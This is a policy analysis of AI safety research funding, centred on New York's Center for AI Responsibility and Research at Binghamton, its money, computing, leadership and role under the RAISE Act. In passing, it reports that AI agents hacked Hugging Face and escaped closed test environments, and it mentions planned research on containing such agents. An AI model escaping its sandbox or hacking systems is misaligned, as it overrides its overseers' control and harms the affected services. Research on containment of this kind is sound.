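Universities can also lose a government partner. In February 2024 the University at Albany joined a consortium that would support the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing advanced models. The consortium had more than 200 members, including companies, universities and nonprofits (Nolan, 2024, *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*).

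Albany planned to help develop tests for potentially harmful AI capabilities, ways to build generative AI securely, and facilities for testing new systems. It would also study how AI interacts with society. Its Center for Advanced Red Teaming, which dates from 2019, would contribute its experience of simulating attacks to find weaknesses in a system's defenses.

Joining did not necessarily bring the university any money. Members signed a research agreement offering the institute their support, and Nolan mentions no federal payment in return. Albany had already announced in 2023 that it would add 27 faculty members specializing in AI across 20 departments, and 18 of them started that autumn. The university had planned those posts itself, so they did not depend on federal decisions.

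The federal government soon changed direction. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, about a year after her appointment and a few weeks after President Donald Trump took office, leaving the institute's future uncertain (Insurance Journal, 2025). She had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release.

In March 2025 the institute's parent agency sent the consortium's members a revised agreement. Wired reported that the agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and that the agency asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

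The change probably reduced Albany's influence more than its income. Red teaming still fits a program concerned with national security, but research on AI's effects on society fits less well. A university that had built its AI safety work around the consortium would have had to rewrite its plans within about a year of joining.

Britain made a similar change of name in February 2025, with very different results. Its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, not bias or freedom of speech. After the change, the institute started both its Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, and British universities could apply for more AI safety money than before.

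A new name is therefore a poor guide to what a government will fund. However, both governments moved away from fairness and bias, which affects broad responsible AI institutes more than alignment groups. An alignment researcher can describe work on keeping AI agents under control as security without changing it, which is harder for someone who studies discrimination in hiring software.

Cuts to American research funding also affected the two kinds of center unequally. In spring 2025 NSF canceled more than a thousand grants, many on diversity or misinformation, subjects that responsible AI institutes often study. The White House then proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, though Congress kept most of the money. The last deadline for NSF's own AI safety program passed a year before Trump took office, so the cuts do not explain why that program ended.

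Federal cuts would not directly affect the Austin initiative's known grants, which come from philanthropists. Maryland's institute for trustworthy AI is more exposed because it has federal funding. But even an AI safety center with a secure private grant could wait years for a professorship its university had planned to create. When a university loses federal grants in medicine or physics, it also loses the overhead that came with them and has less to spend on new posts in every subject. Harvard and Stanford both froze some hiring in 2025.

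Government interest does not guarantee steady funding. Britain, for example, dropped its plan for a second round of the Alignment Project. American universities can sometimes turn to their state for funding instead. New York committed money to an AI safety center in its public university system, which includes Albany, about seven months after the federal government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

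## New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research, examined closely

A wealthy alumnus, the state government and a public university all back New York's AI safety center, which is an unusual combination. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it in January 2026 as a center at Binghamton University and again in November as a statewide network. That makes it a good case for the five questions about durability, which concern money, permanent posts, departures, new research and the host's commitment.

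### The two launches

On January 21, Hochul announced the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). Tom Secunda, a Binghamton alumnus who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, led a group of donors who gave $30 million. SUNY was to add $25 million in capital funding. According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), a national search for leaders and affiliated faculty would begin immediately.

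The center made little news over the next few months. In *Empire AI Newsletter, June 2026*, Keshav (2026) still described it in the same terms used in January. Meanwhile, AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, a new supercomputer for the state's universities came fully online in August, and state officials were preparing to apply a new AI safety law.

On November 10, a week after the state's elections, Hochul relaunched the center as the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. It now had more than 80 scientists, who would stay at their home institutions, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research, became interim co-directors. Both already had demanding jobs at private universities. Ten months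 after SUNY promised a search, nobody had announced a permanent director.

| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A center at Binghamton | A statewide network based at Binghamton |
| People | Leaders and faculty still to be recruited | More than 80 scientists at their home institutions, with more recruiting planned |
| Leadership | National search | Two interim co-directors |
| Main emphasis | Trustworthy AI that serves the public | Independent tests of the most advanced models |
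| Role in state law | None mentioned | Helping the state assess companies' safety plans |

The center's emphasis changed more than its purpose, which included safety from the start. In January, SUNY promised "foundational technical research into safety, security, and transparency", and Secunda wanted independent researchers to test AI systems. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* lists four main subjects: "values alignment", which includes safeguards against harmful and unexpected behavior; security; explaining how AI systems reach decisions; and making scientific research with AI repeatable.

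By November, Hochul was talking mostly about powerful models and the companies that build them. In *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, Spangler (2026) called the center a state testing facility. FingerLakes1.com's list of recruiting areas includes several subjects that SUNY had not mentioned in January, such as mathematical proofs that a system behaves correctly, hardware security and biosecurity. Fair and accessible AI, which had been mentioned in January, had become much less prominent.

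The bigger changes were that the state made the center a network, possibly so that work could start sooner, and that its researchers would now also advise the officials who apply the new law.

### What the money can and cannot buy

Capital funding can pay for laboratories, offices and equipment, but normally not for the people who use them. The $25 million is also less certain than January's announcement implied. In its FAQ, Binghamton University calls the money "proposed" and says it is still seeking state funding for a permanent building. For now, the center has temporary premises on Vestal Parkway, near the campus. It is unclear whether the legislature has approved the full sum.

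FingerLakes1.com also mentions state operating support but gives no amount. Regular support would do more for the center's survival than a building, because it could cover salaries after the gift is spent.

Binghamton describes the $30 million gift as "operating dollars" for the center's leadership, faculty researchers and research, so it does not appear to be an endowment. The university has not said how long the money should last. Spent evenly over ten years, it would provide $3 million a year, compared with $1.2 million a year indefinitely from an endowment of the same size with a 4 percent payout. At the salaries assumed earlier for American universities, $3 million would pay for five professors and ten postdoctoral researchers, with $700,000 left for students, staff and travel.

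The number of new posts is unknown. Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) reports that the center will "employ" about 80 scientists, but paying 80 professors $260,000 each would cost $20.8 million a year and use up the $30 million gift in less than 18 months. The scientists presumably keep their existing salaries, and the center may pay for some of their research.

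New posts will therefore have to come from the recruiting drive. Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* still lists attracting and keeping faculty at Binghamton among its aims. If most of the new professors went to Cornell or Columbia instead, the network might do better research, but Binghamton would have less reason to keep funding it.

In the January announcement, SUNY also said that "as part of the capital funding commitment," Binghamton "will engage in a rebranding to more fully align to the SUNY name and ...". SUNY said the rebranding was meant to draw attention to its leadership in research and to recognize the campus's role in the state's public higher education system. It said it was working on a similar process with each of its "University Centers", its main research campuses.

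The clause concerns the campus rather than the center, so it does not make the center what critics call branding. It suggests that SUNY wanted publicity in return for its money. But SUNY was asking its other research campuses to do much the same, so Binghamton might have had to change its logo anyway.

### Computing power and access to models

The center's computing power comes from Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes that share machines at the University at Buffalo. The consortium's backers have committed over $500 million, and the state may supply up to $340 million of that as capital funding, according to the Central New York Business Journal.

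Empire AI's first system, Alpha, started work in October 2024. RPI's *Empire AI* lists 24 computers with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each, or 192 in all. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and has 288 newer GPUs, according to UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta*. UBNow (2026), the University at Buffalo's news service, reports that Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI models and 40 times its capacity for running them. UAlbany's figures are lower, at up to 7 times for training and 20 times for running. A third system, Gamma, should be fully operational in the first half of 2028, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*.

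Hochul said in November that the scientists would have "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector". That is wrong if government laboratories are included. Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 37,000 GPUs, though they are older and slower than Beta's. Her earlier claim, in SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), that Beta was the country's most powerful academic research computer is more plausible.

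The center has to share these machines with researchers in other fields. Empire AI's users also study proteins and design batteries, and by February Binghamton alone had ten approved projects on Alpha, according to the university. Beta is powerful enough for safety researchers to run large open models, retrain them and examine their inner workings.

Testing a leading company's model takes less computing power than building it, but it requires access to the model. No company appears to have promised the center more access than an ordinary customer gets. Customers can try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, but they cannot look inside it, test it before release, or examine models that the company uses only internally. Even the federal AI Safety Institute needed the companies' agreement to test models before release.

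Morrisett gave Hell Gate two examples of the planned research. One is how to stop AI agents from escaping closed test environments, as happened in the Hugging Face case. Scientists can do much of that work with open models. The other is how best to evaluate the safeguards companies put on their products. Outsiders may not have enough access to do this.

A company might also hesitate to put an unreleased model on a shared university computer. Columbia tells its researchers that Empire AI is not certified to hold sensitive data such as medical records. The center may therefore need its own, more secure system, which would be a good use of capital funding.

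### The state safety law

The center's most distinctive feature is its connection to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers of the largest and most advanced models must register with the state by then. They must also publish safety frameworks, their plans for managing severe risks. Developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper.

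Hell Gate reports that the center's researchers will assess the safety frameworks. FingerLakes1.com reports that, at the state's request, the center will also work with DIGIT, the state office that runs the registration system. The state probably needs the help, since its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

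An expert needs no special access to judge whether a company's safety plan covers the right risks and sets clear limits. Testing whether the safeguards work is harder because it requires access to the company's models, and none of the duties reported so far would oblige a company to give the center that access.

Advising the state gives the center a reason to exist that a grant-funded research group lacks, since companies will keep producing frameworks as they release new models. But the state can stop asking for this work. Hochul signed the act a month before she announced the center, so the law probably does not guarantee it a role. A federal law that overrode state AI rules could also remove much of the work.

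The arrangement makes the center less independent of the state while leaving it fairly independent of AI companies. According to Empire AI, Secunda, the main donor, chairs its board, and Wing is a member. The same small group therefore influences the center's money, leadership and computers. This makes planning easier, but it could be awkward if the center's scientists wanted to criticize Empire AI or the governor's AI policy.

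### Whether it is the first of its kind

In January, SUNY called the center the first independent AI research center at any public university in the United States, but it did not define "independent". The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, also a public university, has studied AI safety since 2016 and started with a philanthropic grant. If "independent" means free of AI companies' money, Berkeley's center arguably came first. If it means independent of university departments, Binghamton has not shown that its center can appoint professors by itself.

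SUNY had other AI centers too. The University at Buffalo already had an Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science, according to FuzeHub's *SUNY Symposium Amplifies UB’s Role in AI Study, Development*. In spring 2025, SUNY was also setting up its INSPIRE Center for research on AI education, University at Buffalo (2025) reported.

In November, Hochul called the center the country's first statewide AI research institute, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). That may well be true, since no other state seems to have organized its universities to test advanced models and help apply a safety law. Hell Gate was wrong to call it the nation's first academic center focused on AI safety, since the first opened at least a decade earlier. Binghamton's website more modestly calls it "one of the nation's first centers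 aimed at ethical AI research".

### Will it last?

The center has better prospects than most of its contemporaries. Its first gift is more than five times the grant that launched Berkeley's center, and it did not come from the field's usual donors. Secunda's earlier gift for Binghamton's work with Empire AI depended on the state approving the consortium, according to the university, so he has some history of using donations to bring in public money.

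Political support looks secure for now. Hochul plans to make AI regulation a main topic of her next annual address, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026). Her new term runs until the end of 2030. The 80 scientists have jobs elsewhere, so a late payment would not put them out of work.

Those jobs are also the center's main weakness. A scientist who already has a laboratory at Columbia can join the network, put the network's name on a few papers and leave without changing much. The same is true of the two interim directors, neither of whom comes from Binghamton. If the gift ran out, nearly everyone could return to their previous work, and Binghamton might be left with little more than a temporary office.

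It is also too early to know how much of the research will be new. Binghamton has published five examples of its existing AI research, including detecting AI-generated images, studying online hate speech and building robots for visually impaired people. Only one, on making large models more secure and reliable, is close to the center's November agenda. The center held an invitation-only meeting of researchers, officials and companies on November 12–14, according to Binghamton University's *Fall Summit*. The university announced afterwards, in a headline carried by Targeted News Service, that the experts had gathered to "sharpen focus" for the center, so its research plans were probably still unsettled.

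On balance, the center will probably still exist in 2030, because it has money, a public task and a governor who has staked some of her reputation on it. Whether it will be more than a grant program with a shared name is much less certain. These facts would decide it:

- **Leadership.** A permanent director with a post at Binghamton would tie the center to its host. A series of interim directors from other universities would not.
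- **Posts.** The best sign would be new tenure-track professors whose salaries Binghamton or the state has agreed to pay after the gift is spent. People hired in 2027 will not normally have come up for tenure by 2030, but it will be clear who has stayed.
- **State money.** The legislature could approve the building and still provide nothing for salaries. A recurring line for the center in the state budget would be stronger evidence of support.
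- **The gift.** By 2030 Binghamton should know how much of the $30 million remains and whether Secunda or anyone else will add to it.
- **Access.** An agreement to test a company's models before release would make the center much more useful, especially if the company could not block publication of the results.
- **Use by the state.** If officials have questioned or fined a company because of the center's findings, a later governor will find it harder to do without the center.
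- **Research.** The members' papers should differ from what they published before 2026, and some should come from collaborations that the network made possible.
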